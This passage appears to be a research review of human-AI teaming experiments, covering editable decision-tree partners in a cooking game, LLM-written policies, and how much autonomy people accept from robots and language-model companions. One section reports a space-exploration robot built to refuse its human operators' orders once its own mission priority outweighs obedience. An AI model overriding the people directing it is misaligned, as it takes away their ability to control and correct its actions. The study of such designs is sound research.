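People may also have liked the behaviour they chose for their partner. Someone who discourages the AI from serving gets to do the serving themselves, and they might enjoy that just as much if the AI had left it to them unasked.

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play a game in which a person and an AI catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. Each person played with two of five AI partners and picked a favourite, first with one number of targets on the screen and then with another. Nobody could adjust the partners, which differed only in how much they took the person into account:

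- The "Ignorant" partner planned the best route for itself and took targets the person was already chasing. People chose it in only 20% of comparisons when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful.
- The "Omit" partner planned in the same way but left alone any target the person was going for. People chose it 65% and 62% of the time, and its teams scored about as well as the Ignorant partner's.
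- The "Bottom-Feeder" went for the least valuable targets and left the best to the person. It was the favourite when targets were scarce, at 67%, but fell to 44% when there were plenty and chasing cheap ones was a waste.

The gap between the person's score and the AI's predicted which partner people chose, while either score alone predicted little. People particularly disliked scoring lower than the AI. When targets were scarce, they also avoided partners that took targets from them. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want a partner that lets them contribute meaningfully.

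People liked working with the Ignorant partner less because it kept taking their targets. Predictability doesn't seem to explain the difference, since people said they understood its intentions about as well as the other partners'.

The kitchen's settings may have let people build something like the Omit partner. If so, people might feel most of the same goodwill toward a partner with no settings menu that noticed them reaching for a plate and went to fetch onions instead. McDonald and Gonzalez's comparison with a fixed partner can't test this, because that partner's settings were random, regardless of which job the person wanted. Testing it would require comparing the controllable partner with one that yields automatically.

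## What happened when people edited their partner's rules

McDonald and Gonzalez's settings offered nine versions of one partner, and the researchers didn't compare the scores of teams with and without control. Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) did compare scores in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, and they gave people deeper control by letting them rewrite their partner's policy between rounds. In a kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who edited their partner scored higher than people who couldn't edit the same partner. But a neural-network partner that nobody could edit did at least as well there, and clearly better in a kitchen where cooperation was forced.

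A small demonstration shows why people might want to edit a partner. The researchers played Coordination Ring with one of the AI cooks that Carroll and colleagues had trained. The human player put ingredients on the counter for the AI to pick up, which saves both cooks a lot of walking. The AI stood still for about 80% of the round, and the team scored 0. When the player instead carried ingredients clockwise round the ring, as the AI did, the team scored 40. The player had no way to tell the AI about the better plan.

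### A partner with readable rules

The partner's policy was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. The questions concern 13 facts about the kitchen, such as what each cook is holding and whether a soup is ready. The actions are whole errands, such as "get an onion", and a separate route planner works out the steps. Each leaf, or end point of the tree, gives the probabilities with which the AI randomly picks each errand. Leaves with a single fixed action would have been easier to read, but trees built that way didn't learn to play as well.

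Reinforcement learning works through many small adjustments, and a small adjustment to a yes-or-no question usually changes nothing. During training, each question therefore has a soft version:

*y* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*w* · *x* − *b*)))

Here *x* is the list of facts, *w* is each fact's weight, *b* is a threshold and *α* sets how sharply the answer switches. The result *y* lies between 0 (no) and 1 (yes). The AI acts on a hard yes or no about a single fact, but when it learns, it uses the slope of the soft version to work out which way to adjust.

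Larger trees learned better, so Paleja and colleagues trained trees with 256 leaves and then removed every branch that the AI could never reach. For example, if an earlier check has found that a soup is ready, a second check will always give a yes, so its "no" branch can go. This pruning didn't change the AI's behaviour, but it reduced the tree to three leaves in the optional kitchen and two in the forced one, where the AI chose its errands using a single question.

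Between rounds, people could add or remove questions, change which fact a question was about, and change the errands and probabilities at each leaf. The tree could be up to four questions deep, with at most 16 leaves, and there was no time limit.

### One edit, step by step

In the optional kitchen, a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50 points and a soup with one ingredient earns 30. The cooks can make mixed soups by passing ingredients across a central counter. Suppose, as an invented example, that the onions are on the AI's side, the tomatoes are on the person's side, and the AI starts with this tree:

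- Is the AI holding an onion?
  - **Yes:** put it in a pot (100%).
  - **No:** is a soup ready?
    - **Yes:** serve it (100%).
    - **No:** get an onion (100%).

This AI never shares its onions. To change that, the person replaces the first leaf with a new question:

- Is the AI holding an onion?
  - **Yes:** is there already an onion on the counter?
    - **Yes:** put this one in a pot (100%).
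    - **No:** put this one on the counter (100%).
  - **No:** as before.

The AI now keeps one onion within the person's reach, replaces it when the person takes it, and puts the rest in its own pots.

A quicker edit would keep the original three leaves and change the first to "pot 50%, counter 50%". The AI would then put about half its onions on the counter whether or not the person was using them, and the counter might fill up. Changing the leaf to "counter 100%" would be worse, because the AI would never fill a pot.

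Even the better edit covers only half of the exchange. If the person puts a tomato on the counter, the AI will ignore it until the person adds a rule for that too. Editing can express plans that behaviour shaping can't, because none of the behaviour-shaping settings involves the counter, but the person has to work out the whole plan.

### Five conditions

Fifty people aged 18 to 32 took part, mostly engineering students, with ten assigned at random to each condition. They played four rounds in each kitchen and were to aim for their highest score in the fourth. Both cooks moved in step with each other, so a fast AI couldn't run up the score by itself. The conditions differed in the partner and in what happened between rounds:

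- **Human edits:** The person could change the tree.
- **AI retrains:** The AI updated a model of the person from their recent play, practised with that model for five minutes, and kept its new tree unless it did worse in simulation. The person then saw the tree.
- **Tree shown:** The person saw the tree, which never changed.
- **Tree hidden:** The partner had the same unchanging tree, but the person didn't see it.
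- **Neural network:** The partner was a Fictitious Co-Play cook, trained with a pool of 96 partners as in Strouse and colleagues' study. It never changed, and people couldn't see how it made decisions.

In each kitchen, all four tree conditions started from the same tree. Comparing "human edits" with "tree shown" therefore tests the effect of being able to edit the rules, and comparing "tree shown" with "tree hidden" tests the effect of seeing them.

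The neural network was the much stronger partner at the start. The table shows the partners' average scores in simulated games with their training teammates. It also includes two scripts that the researchers wrote for the optional kitchen.

| | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 315 | 171 |
| Neural network | 403 | 295 |
| Script: each cook works alone | – | 306 |
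| Script: cooks share ingredients | – | 408 |

### What happened to the scores

Paleja and colleagues separately analysed each person's best score over the four rounds and their score in the final round. The table shows which condition scored significantly higher. A dash means they reported no significant difference.

| Comparison | Forced, best round | Forced, final round | Optional, best round | Optional, final round |
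|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human edits or tree shown | – | – | Human edits | Human edits |
| Human edits or tree hidden | – | – | Human edits | – |
| Human edits or AI retrains | – | – | Human edits | – |
| Tree shown or tree hidden | – | – | – | – |
| Neural network or human edits | Neural network | Neural network | – | – |
| Neural network or tree shown | Neural network | Neural network | Neural network | Neural network |
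| Neural network or tree hidden | Neural network | Neural network | Neural network | Neural network |
| Neural network or AI retrains | Neural network | – | Neural network | Neural network |

Editing looks better in the best-round results than in the final-round results, but the best-round results probably overstate its benefit. If someone plays four rounds at the same skill level and their scores vary randomly, their best score will on average be about one standard deviation above their usual score. An edited partner changes from round to round, so its scores may vary more. Its best round could then look better even if edits did harm as often as good. The final round doesn't have this problem, and it was the round people were trying to do well in.

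In the final round, people who edited the tree beat people who only saw it, but didn't significantly beat people who had the same tree hidden from them. There's no obvious reason hiding the tree should help, so the difference between those two results is more likely to be noise from small groups. Since seeing the tree made no detectable difference to the score, the researchers could combine the two groups that didn't edit and compare the editors with 20 people instead of ten.

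Teams in the optional kitchen improved significantly between the first and last rounds in the two conditions where the tree could change, "human edits" and "AI retrains", but not in the other three. This fits the idea that adapting the partner helps, but the researchers tested each condition separately, and a significant improvement in one group but not another doesn't show that the first group improved more.

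In the forced kitchen, no condition improved significantly. Scores with an edited partner fell after the first round and then began to recover. Paleja and colleagues compare this to Tuckman's 1965 model of human teams, in which performance drops while members work out how to collaborate. A simpler explanation is that people's early edits made the partner worse. Neither cook can make a soup alone in this kitchen, so one bad rule can stop the whole team. Some people edited well, and in the last two rounds several of them beat the best score anyone got with the neural network.

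In the optional kitchen, every condition fell well short of the 408 points that two scripted cooks earned by sharing ingredients. That score is hard for a team with a person in it to match, because the script controls both cooks and neither hesitates or gets lost. But even with its training partners, the neural network scored only 295, slightly less than two scripted cooks each working alone. The researchers suspect its training taught it not to rely on others, because about a third of its practice partners acted at random.

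### How people rated the partners

Ratings did not differ between conditions in the forced kitchen, even though the neural network scored significantly higher there than the edited trees.

In the optional kitchen, people rated the collaboration as more fluent with a tree they could edit than with a hidden tree or one that retrained itself, and they viewed the editable tree more positively than the other two. They rated the neural network higher than the hidden tree for fluency, and higher than both the hidden and self-retraining trees for trust and for how much it contributed. Their ratings of the neural network and the editable tree didn't differ significantly.

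Paleja and colleagues conclude that interacting with the tree significantly improved how people saw their partner. However, none of the significant differences they report is between "human edits" and "tree shown", the comparison that would isolate the effect of being able to edit. People who could edit the tree also saw it, and seeing it may account for part of the difference between them and people whose tree was hidden.

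In McDonald and Gonzalez's study, letting people choose the settings raised ratings clearly more than only showing them the settings. In this study, letting people edit their partner's rules raised the score in one kitchen, but the effect on ratings is unclear. The two studies don't contradict each other, because an experiment with ten people per condition will usually fail to detect an effect on ratings as modest as the one McDonald and Gonzalez found.

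### What limited the benefit

The tree started as a poor partner, scoring 171 in the optional kitchen compared with 295 for the neural network. Editing had to close that gap before it could show any advantage, but a poor partner is also easier to improve. The result is good evidence that people can improve a weak partner, but not evidence of whether they would make a strong one better or worse.

The tree had trained with one partner and the neural network with a pool of 96, so they differed in training as well as in type of model. The network's lead therefore doesn't show that readable partners have to be worse, either.

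The small groups matter most for the comparison between editing and the neural network. Each group had only ten people, so the lack of a significant difference in the optional kitchen is weak evidence that the two were equally good.

People also disagreed about how easy the editor was to use. Its usability score averaged 58 with a standard deviation of 28. Some rated it above 75, which the researchers call good, and others below 35, which they call poor.

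People who knew more about decision trees improved more in the optional kitchen and scored higher in its final round. The final-round analysis covers all five conditions, including two in which nobody saw a tree, so the higher scores may not mean that these people were better at editing. Familiarity with trees may partly reflect something else, such as practice at planning or programming. Gaming experience was not significantly related to the score. To find out whether knowing about trees helps people edit them, the researchers would need to test whether it mattered more in the editing condition than in the others.

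Editing also gave people as long as they liked to think about the game. Someone who spends several minutes working out when the AI should share an onion may play better afterwards even if the edit does nothing. One way to test this would be to give each edited tree to a matched participant who did no editing. If these participants scored just as well, the benefit would come from the better tree. A simpler check would be to pair every tree with the same simulated cook and count how many edited trees score higher than the original.

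### Trees written by language models

Language models can now supply the strong, readable starting policy that this experiment lacked. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, had GPT-4o, by now an old model, write a partner for the same cooking game. The method, called Co-π-tree, repeats the following steps ten times:

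1. The language model writes one tree that predicts what the other cook will do next, and a second tree that chooses the AI's action in light of that prediction.
2. It turns both trees into ordinary program code.
3. The program plays the game with a training partner and records the score and what went wrong.
4. If the score is at least as good as the best so far, the new trees replace the old ones. Otherwise the old ones stay.
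5. The language model picks out the one branch that seems to do the most damage and suggests a repair for the next version.

The finished partner runs without the language model, so it can act immediately. It beat every rival method in eight of ten combinations of kitchen and role when paired with AI partners it hadn't trained with. In Counter Circuit it averaged about 117 points, compared with about 40 for Fictitious Co-Play.

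In one example from Cramped Room, three repairs raised the average score from 160 to 187, a gain worth a little over one soup. The original tree always predicted that a partner with empty hands would fetch an onion. After one of the repairs, it predicted that they would fetch a dish if a soup was ready and no pot needed onions.

Another repair contains a mistake that a person could catch by reading it. The AI's cook is supposed to pick up an onion when it is holding a dish and all the pots are idle. A cook can hold only one thing at a time, so this is impossible, and the researchers had specifically warned the language model against it in their instructions. The repaired version still scored better overall, so a rising score didn't guarantee that every rule made sense.

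The example also shows that readable rules may still be hard to edit. The repaired tree has several overlapping rules for a cook with empty hands. Someone who changes one of them might see no effect because another rule applies first. Removing unreachable branches, as Paleja and colleagues did, would help.

Twenty volunteers played with these trees but did not edit them. In all five kitchens, teams scored higher on average with the full version than with either of two simplified versions.

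More recent models can write programs that are strong partners, with no restrictions on the code. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 a description of a game and let them write, test and revise a program to play it. To test the programs with unfamiliar partners, the researchers paired programs from separate runs. In six kitchens from Overcooked V2, a newer version of the game, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged between 130 and 218 points with each other. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play averaged between 1 and 46.

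Chirra and colleagues also gave the models written conventions that human players use in Hanabi, and the models turned them into working programs. This suggests that people could edit a partner by describing the change in words, which might help those who struggled with the tree editor. However, the researchers tested the programs with other programs, including bots trained on human games, not with people.

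People have edited robots' rules with help from language models, but as programmers rather than teammates. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), ten people refined a robot's plan for cleaning a tray by typing requests to a language model. In *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (Styrud, Iovino and colleagues, 2026), 60 people programmed a simulated robot for jobs such as stacking cubes. An AI assistant suggested improvements to the robot's rules, and people could test rules in simulation and lock any they didn't want the assistant to change. People with the full assistant did better than people without it and better than the assistant alone.

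None of these studies had people edit a partner written by a language model and then work beside it. The most useful next experiment would give some people one of these stronger partners to edit, with a simulator to check their changes, and give others the same partner unedited. If editing still raised the score, people would be adding something the AI had not learned in training.

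## What happened when the partner decided more for itself

In experiments that compared more and less autonomous partners, people tended to give higher ratings to those that took the initiative, up to a point, even though the kitchen study suggests that people value control. Autonomy also saved people a lot of effort, but its effect on the team's results was less consistent. It clearly improved them in only two of the experiments below, and in one of the others the AI usually failed when it worked alone.

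### Five versions of the office robot

Salikutluk and colleagues' office experiment is the most similar to the kitchen. Their robot obeyed direct orders in every version, but the versions differed in how much it did unprompted. Fifty people, ten per version, each played three eight-minute trials. Teams earned 5 points for each book or completed folder they put on the shelf and 1 point for each piece of trash they threw away. Someone also had to answer the doorbell in time to receive new deliveries.

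Besides the four fixed levels of autonomy, there was an adaptive version that changed its level to suit the situation. The researchers based its rules on earlier work and on a pilot study. In general, the robot took more initiative when it was confident or when a delay would be costly, and less when its plan required the person to do something different. For example:

- **The person needs a label.** If the robot is sure of the colour, it brings the label. If it is fairly sure, it proposes one and waits for a reply. If it is unsure, it asks what to do.
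- **The doorbell rings.** If the person hasn't noticed or is too far away, the robot answers the door. If the person is nearer, it asks them to go, and goes itself if they refuse.
- **The robot runs out of books.** If the person is about to bring more, it waits and doesn't send a message.

The table gives averages per trial, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The number of messages is calculated from the totals for each version.

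| | None | Low | Moderate | High | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 206 | 197 | 203 | 211 | 220 |
| Commands from the person | 30 | 31 | 19 | 16 | 17.5 |
| Questions and suggestions from the robot | 0 | 73 | 38 | 5 | 21 |
| "The agent is intelligent" | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| "The agent acted like a member of the team" | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |

None of the differences in score was statistically significant. Salikutluk and colleagues write in their abstract that team performance was best with the adaptive robot. Teams with that robot did have the best average score, but this isn't good evidence that adapting helped. Autonomy may still make a difference, because a gap of this size would usually not reach significance with groups of ten.

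The adaptive robot's nine-point lead looks even less impressive because, if the averages are right, it came almost entirely from trash, which the researchers had told participants was less important. Teams with the adaptive robot averaged 25.4 books and 16.6 folders, worth 210 points. Teams with the high-autonomy robot averaged 25.1 books and 17 folders, worth 210.5.

Teams accepted significantly more deliveries with the high-autonomy and adaptive robots than with the other three. The extra deliveries probably earned them few points, because a delivery only topped up the supplies to at most five books and two documents of each type. A team that missed a delivery lost points only if it ran out of things to sort.

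People also gave significantly fewer commands to the three more autonomous robots. (The published counts are not entirely consistent. People gave the high-autonomy robot 16 commands per trial but had only 8.4 interactions with it, a total that should include the commands. Both counts are much lower for this robot than for the one with no autonomy.)

### Too many questions

A robot that asks what to do leaves the decision to a person who may be too busy to make it. The low-autonomy robot asked for instructions about every seven seconds, and people responded to only 27% of its messages. They often missed the messages because they were concentrating on their own work, and replying meant moving a hand from the arrow keys to the mouse. This robot needed as many commands as the one that never asked anything, and its teams had the lowest average score.

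People accepted 66% of the moderate-autonomy robot's suggestions, though some would have preferred it to sort books or answer the door without asking. They were much less receptive to suggestions about their own work. The high-autonomy robot sent messages only when it wanted the person to do something differently, and people answered 16% of them. One person was annoyed that the robot asked them to answer the door when they were already on their way. Others said its requests to put books on a rack, where the robot could sort them, interrupted their work. They wanted the robot to learn their habits and fit in with them.

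People rated the adaptive robot as the most intelligent, but only its lead over the no-autonomy robot was significant. They saw both the high-autonomy and adaptive robots as significantly more like team members than the no-autonomy robot.

Participants gave these ratings after watching replays of their own trials. Before the replays, they rated the no-autonomy robot 4.3 for cooperativeness, about the same as the adaptive robot's 4.2 after the replays. After watching, they lowered the no-autonomy robot's cooperativeness rating to 3.0 and its capability rating from 4.5 to 3.7. Perhaps they had been too busy while playing to notice how much the robot left undone by only following orders.

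### The work of giving orders

In an older experiment, the robot's autonomy made a large difference to whether the team succeeded. Schermerhorn and Scheutz (*Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, 2009) had ten students explore an imaginary planet with a robot. The students "measured rocks" by solving multiplication problems, while the robot had to find a place with a good signal and transmit the results within four minutes, or the mission failed. The robot was a simulation, but the students believed they were controlling a real one in another room.

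Each student did three runs with a robot that only followed orders and three with one that would look for a signal and start transmitting by itself when time was short. Teams with the autonomous robot transmitted their results in an average of 2.6 of the three runs, compared with 0.8 for teams with the other robot. Students also gave the autonomous robot fewer commands (54 versus 80). They solved the same number of problems with both robots (6.4) and got slightly more of them right with the autonomous one, though that difference could easily be chance.

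On a scale from 1 to 9, students rated the autonomous robot 7.0 and the obedient robot 3.5 for acting like a member of the team. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, so the evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. The difference would narrowly miss the 5% significance threshold in an ordinary two-sided test.

Planning can take even more time than giving orders. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2015), had 24 people build a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. The team had to fetch and assemble eight kits of parts, and no two workers could use the same station at once. Each person tried assigning everyone's tasks, choosing only their own, and having the robot assign everything. The robot's scheduling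 software put the tasks in order each time.

| Who assigned the tasks | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| The person chose their own, the robot assigned the rest | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| The robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

Teams whose tasks the robot assigned finished almost six minutes sooner than teams whose tasks the person assigned. Most of the gap came from planning, but assembly was also significantly faster. People were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign them themselves. Gombolay and colleagues had expected people to like sharing the decision best. One person who preferred the robot's planning said that planning for three workers was "a headache". Another objected that taking thinking away from workers was "soul-sucking".

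The Lego participants let a robot decide what they themselves would do, which the office participants had disliked. One likely reason is that the Lego robot assigned the work before anyone had started, while the office robot interrupted people who already had a plan. Scheduling the Lego work was also hard, and the software was good at it, whereas most people can easily decide for themselves whether to put a book on a rack.

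The preference may also depend on people's expectations of robots. In a second experiment, a human co-leader appeared to draw up the schedules, but the same software secretly produced them. People's ratings then depended much less on who assigned the tasks. Gombolay and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people expect less of robots and so are more impressed by one that can plan.

The participants were students and young professionals who worked with the robot for a single 90-minute session. The researchers acknowledge that factory workers who have to do the assigned jobs every day and might worry about being replaced may feel differently.

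### Losing track of the partner

A more autonomous partner takes less work to direct, but it can be harder to know what it is doing. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, predicted that this difficulty would eventually cancel out the benefits of autonomy. They tested this with 24 students, who each worked with a software agent to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The student and the agent couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in its current room.

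Each student played at four levels of autonomy. At the first, the agent needed a command for every small step, such as entering a room. The second combined some of those steps. At the third, the student could tell the agent to find a block of a certain colour, and the agent decided where to look. At the fourth, the student told the agent to achieve the goal, and it did everything else. The agent never made a mistake in its work, but it reported only when it had finished a task.

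As autonomy increased, students found the agent less demanding to work with but harder to keep track of. The average completion time improved and then got worse at the highest level, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences weren't significant (*p* = 0.20). The highest level wasn't the fastest for 83% of students, but chance alone would produce 75% if the four levels were equally good, so this isn't strong support for the prediction.

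Teams showed more signs of poor coordination at the highest level. The agent blocked students' way into rooms far more often, and the student and agent sometimes fetched blocks of the same colour, which wasted one of the trips. Teams lost only ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them at this level. When asked which team had performed best, 63% of students chose the third level and only 17% the fourth. They also most wanted to play with the third version again. One student described it as "automatic, but still have control".

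At the highest level of autonomy, students could no longer influence which block the agent fetched next, and they didn't know which one it was fetching. We therefore can't tell how much of their preference for the third level came from wanting control and how much from wanting information. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out messages about what the agent was doing, so their results apply to autonomy without communication. The office robot told people when it switched tasks, and there's no sign that high autonomy hurt that team.

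### When the AI is less reliable than the person

Unlike the agent in the blocks game, which carried out its work perfectly, the AI that Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) tested in *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* made many mistakes, on a task where mistakes could harm a real patient. Doctors can treat some strokes by passing a thin wire through the arteries towards the brain and removing a clot. Eleven clinicians and two medical students steered such a wire through a 3D-printed model of a patient's arteries, watching it on live X-ray. They could push or pull the wire and turn it, and the AI could take over either movement or both.

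| Who controlled the wire | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|
| The person, by hand | 100% |
| The person, through a robot | 95% |
| The person, through a robot, with advice from the AI on a screen | 92–97% |
| The person pushed and the AI turned | 92–97% |
| The AI pushed and the person turned | 38% |
| The AI took over for a fixed stretch | 92% |
| The AI took over while the person held down a button | 97% |
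| The AI alone | 23% |

The AI had learned entirely in simulation, where it succeeded 81% of the time, and it performed badly with the physical model. Fischer and colleagues emphasise that most of the shared modes succeeded about four times as often as the AI alone. But people using the robot without the AI did just as well. In the shared modes, people made up for the AI's mistakes. There's no clear evidence that the AI helped them succeed more often, and it didn't make them significantly faster.

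The two modes in which the person and the AI each controlled one movement had very different results. When the person pushed the wire, they could stop before a fork and wait for the AI to turn the tip the right way. When the AI pushed, the person couldn't stop the wire, so it could move forward before they had finished turning it, and runs failed when it got trapped in the wrong branch.

The AI had control only while people held the button down, so they could also stop it by letting go. They most often pressed the button at the start of a run, and sometimes near a difficult fork after failing to get past it themselves. They tended to let go when the AI entered the wrong branch. The button mode had the highest success rate of any robotic mode, but its five-point lead over the mode with a fixed stretch is only about two runs, if the runs were split evenly.

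Eight of the 11 clinicians ranked steering by hand first. Two preferred having the AI take over part of the route, and one preferred its advice. Six gave last place to the mode in which the AI pushed. Steering by hand was also about twice as fast as using the robot, so the clinicians preferred it partly because it was a familiar method that worked better, and not only because it left them in control instead of the AI.

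### Adapting to people instead of taking instructions

People may not need to control a partner that can work out what they want. In Mayer and colleagues' target-catching game, for example, people liked a considerate partner that left their targets alone, and they didn't have to choose any settings.

Considerate behaviour is harder when the partner can't always see the person. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, trained an AI cook for a kitchen game in which each cook sees only a 7-by-7 square area around itself. Their method works as follows:

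1. Record games between many AI cooks, and train a "teacher" model to represent their different styles of play. The teacher sees what both cooks could see.
2. Train a "student" model to recognise the same styles from one cook's view alone.
3. Use the student model to generate a wide variety of practice partners for the final cook.
4. While the final cook practises, train part of its network to predict where its partner is, where it will go, what it will do in the next few steps and what it tends to do over a longer period. The game supplies the correct answers during training.
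5. Feed the network's internal summary of these predictions, along with how uncertain it is about the partner's location, into the part that chooses the cook's actions.

When the cook plays with a person, it no longer gets the correct answers and has to rely on what it has seen.

Yang and colleagues first tested the cook with unfamiliar AI partners. These partners had trained with extra rewards or penalties for jobs such as plating food and washing dishes, much like the weights in behaviour shaping, so they had strong preferences that were hidden from the cook. In an open kitchen, the teams averaged 249 points, compared with 166 for the best rival method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they averaged 126, compared with 77. Scores did not clearly improve in a kitchen where the cook and its partner had to cooperate. Without the predictions about its partner, the cook's score in the open kitchen fell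 to 182.

Then 66 people each played with this cook and two other autonomous cooks, without knowing which was which. They scored highest with the new cook, ranked it first most often for ease of cooperation and gave it the best average rating in all six survey categories. The researchers conclude that people found it more predictable as well as more adaptable. At least compared with the other two, it doesn't seem to have had the problem Klein and colleagues had worried about, that a system becomes harder to predict when it adapts on its own initiative.

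Better adaptation can therefore improve both perceived and actual teamwork. But nobody could adjust any of the three cooks, so we don't know whether people would still have wanted settings. An experiment could test this by comparing an ordinary partner and an adaptive one, each with and without a settings menu. If the menu raised ratings by 1.5 steps for the ordinary partner but only 0.3 for the adaptive one, adaptation would have replaced most of the menu's benefit. The study would have to be large, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting one effect of the same size.

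A partner that adapts to people also has to guess well. The researchers deliberately made the office robot get some label colours wrong, which confused and frustrated people in the pilot study. One complained that the robot was going to bring a blue label when there were two green documents. In the main experiment, people mostly worked around the mistakes by giving the robot a new order or switching to a document that matched the label. These mistakes wasted only a little time, and people could correct the robot directly. A partner that guesses wrong and takes no orders would be more of a problem.

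### Why people might want control in one task and not another

These results conflict less than they seem to with the preference for controllable partners in McDonald and Gonzalez's kitchen, partly because controlling the cook took little work. People chose its settings with a few clicks before the round, and the cook then did everything else by itself, whereas the office robot with no autonomy needed a command about every 16 seconds. The controllable cook was in this sense highly autonomous, and people may have liked it for some of the same reasons that others liked the more independent robots.

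The alternative to control also differed between studies. Without control, people in the kitchen had a partner with random settings, some of which made it avoid useful work. In the Lego experiment, they had scheduling software that planned faster and better than they did. It's reasonable to want control in the first case and give it up in the second. The clinicians, whose AI was much less reliable than they were, mostly preferred to steer by hand.

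The stakes were low in almost all of these experiments. Salikutluk and colleagues cite an interview study on responding to cyberattacks, in which people wanted more control when the stakes were high and accepted more autonomy when they were low. They also cite a field study of software that could switch people's electricity tariffs. Half the participants let it act semi-autonomously, the rest kept it at the lowest level of autonomy, and none chose full autonomy. Some may never have got round to changing the setting, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people who enjoy an autonomous partner in a game would want one to manage their electricity tariffs.

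Autonomy may also be easier to accept when people can overrule it. The office robot always obeyed in the end, and clinicians could stop the AI by letting go of the button. The Lego robot's schedule was final, and some participants suggested letting people override it if they became bored or overwhelmed.

Schermerhorn and Scheutz's space robot is the exception, because it could refuse orders. It gave each of its goals a priority, calculated as importance × urgency. Obeying orders had a constant priority of 1,200 × 0.5 = 600. Transmitting the results had an importance of 1,600, and its urgency rose steadily from 0 to 0.46 over the four minutes. After *t* seconds, its priority was therefore

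1,600 × 0.46 × *t* / 240

which passes 600 after about 196 seconds. From then on, transmitting took precedence over any order that conflicted with it. The robot could also refuse orders somewhat earlier, while it was looking for a signal.

Nine of the ten students gave the autonomous robot an order that it refused. Yet they rated it no more disobedient than the robot that always obeyed (4.6 and 4.7 out of 9), and if anything more cooperative. The robot apologised and explained what it was doing, and it refused orders only to complete a transmission that the students knew was essential to the mission, so they had no reason to object. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned to study a robot whose independent decisions harmed the mission, a much harder test of whether people accept a partner they can't overrule.

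## Commands, discussion and plan approval with language-model agents

People in the kitchen and office experiments chose from options a designer had listed in advance. When a language model is the partner, or sits between the person and the partner, people can ask for anything in their own words. But the AI then has to work out what they meant, and talking takes time.

People in the experiments below usually preferred the version that let them direct the AI or helped them do so. But they didn't always feel more in control with that version, and the work didn't always go better. Several of these agents work for a person more than beside them, so the results apply less directly to a shared workspace.

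### From words to actions

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *F.A.C.U.L*, built an AI companion for *Arena Breakout: Infinite*, a commercial shooting game. Players of such games usually direct AI teammates with a "command wheel", a menu of orders such as "attack" and "retreat" that doesn't let them name a target. Players can tell this companion to "take cover behind that tree". It handles a spoken command as follows:

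1. Speech recognition turns the command into text.
2. A small, fast language model splits the text into separate orders, identifies the action and target in each, and estimates how confident it is.
3. If its confidence is low, a larger language model takes over and writes a short program from actions the companion can perform, such as moving, attacking or opening a door.
4. The system matches the description of the target to objects in the game, taking into account how far away they are and in which direction.
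5. The companion carries out the order and replies aloud.

The system responded in about 0.6 seconds on average and interpreted 87.2% of commands correctly. The test used 2,550 commands from 100 sessions, so a player could expect roughly three misinterpretations in a session of about 25 commands. A settings menu avoids this kind of error, although a cook controlled that way may respond weakly to "Discourage".

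Speech also hides the companion's limited set of actions, whereas a command wheel displays every available order. If a player asks the companion to count down, it has to refuse because nobody programmed a countdown. It also has trouble with "the second window from the left on the second floor" because it has a poor understanding of how parts of a building relate to each other.

The companion can also respond to remarks that aren't orders. When a player says "I'm thirsty", it brings water. The player mentions a need and the AI chooses what to do about it, so this is partly control and partly the AI's own initiative. It also refuses some orders it understands, such as attacking a teammate.

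Wei and colleagues asked 24 regular players to compare the companion with random human teammates, AI teammates controlled through a command wheel, and playing alone. Players most often chose the companion and the human teammates for enjoyment and help with winning. The companion did best for interaction, following commands, efficient collaboration and casual play. The command wheel came last on most questions.

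Wei and colleagues don't report how often players won in each mode, so we know only what players thought helped. The participants had also all used the companion before, and may have kept using it because they liked it. The results suggest that players would rather speak than use a command wheel. But none of the four modes had an AI teammate that made its own decisions, so the results don't show whether players prefer controlling an AI to letting it act on its own.

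### A companion that leaves nothing to do

Zhang, Zhao and Simeone (2026), in *What Can I Do for You*, did test an autonomous companion. In their virtual-reality puzzle, players open a door by pushing five coloured stones onto circles of the same colours. Twenty-four people each played in four modes, in an order that the researchers balanced across participants:

- **Solo:** The player moves all the stones.
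- **Commands:** The player makes the plan and tells the companion what to do, for example to push the red stone onto its circle.
- **Discussion:** The companion proposes a way to divide the work. Once the player agrees, they carry it out together.
- **Autonomy:** The companion moves all the stones while the player watches.

The companion used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old language model. It received the positions of the stones directly from the game and could only move to a place or push a stone. In a pilot with ten other people, it carried out 46 of 48 commands correctly at the first attempt. It did better than the shooter's companion, but its game left much less room for misunderstanding.

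The table gives average workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, and an experience score that combines eleven ratings, including enjoyment, challenge and autonomy.

| Mode | Workload | Experience | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 7.23 | 5.47 | 3 |
| Commands | 5.59 | 6.16 | 10 |
| Discussion | 5.06 | 5.89 | 11 |
| Autonomy | 3.69 | 2.61 | 0 |

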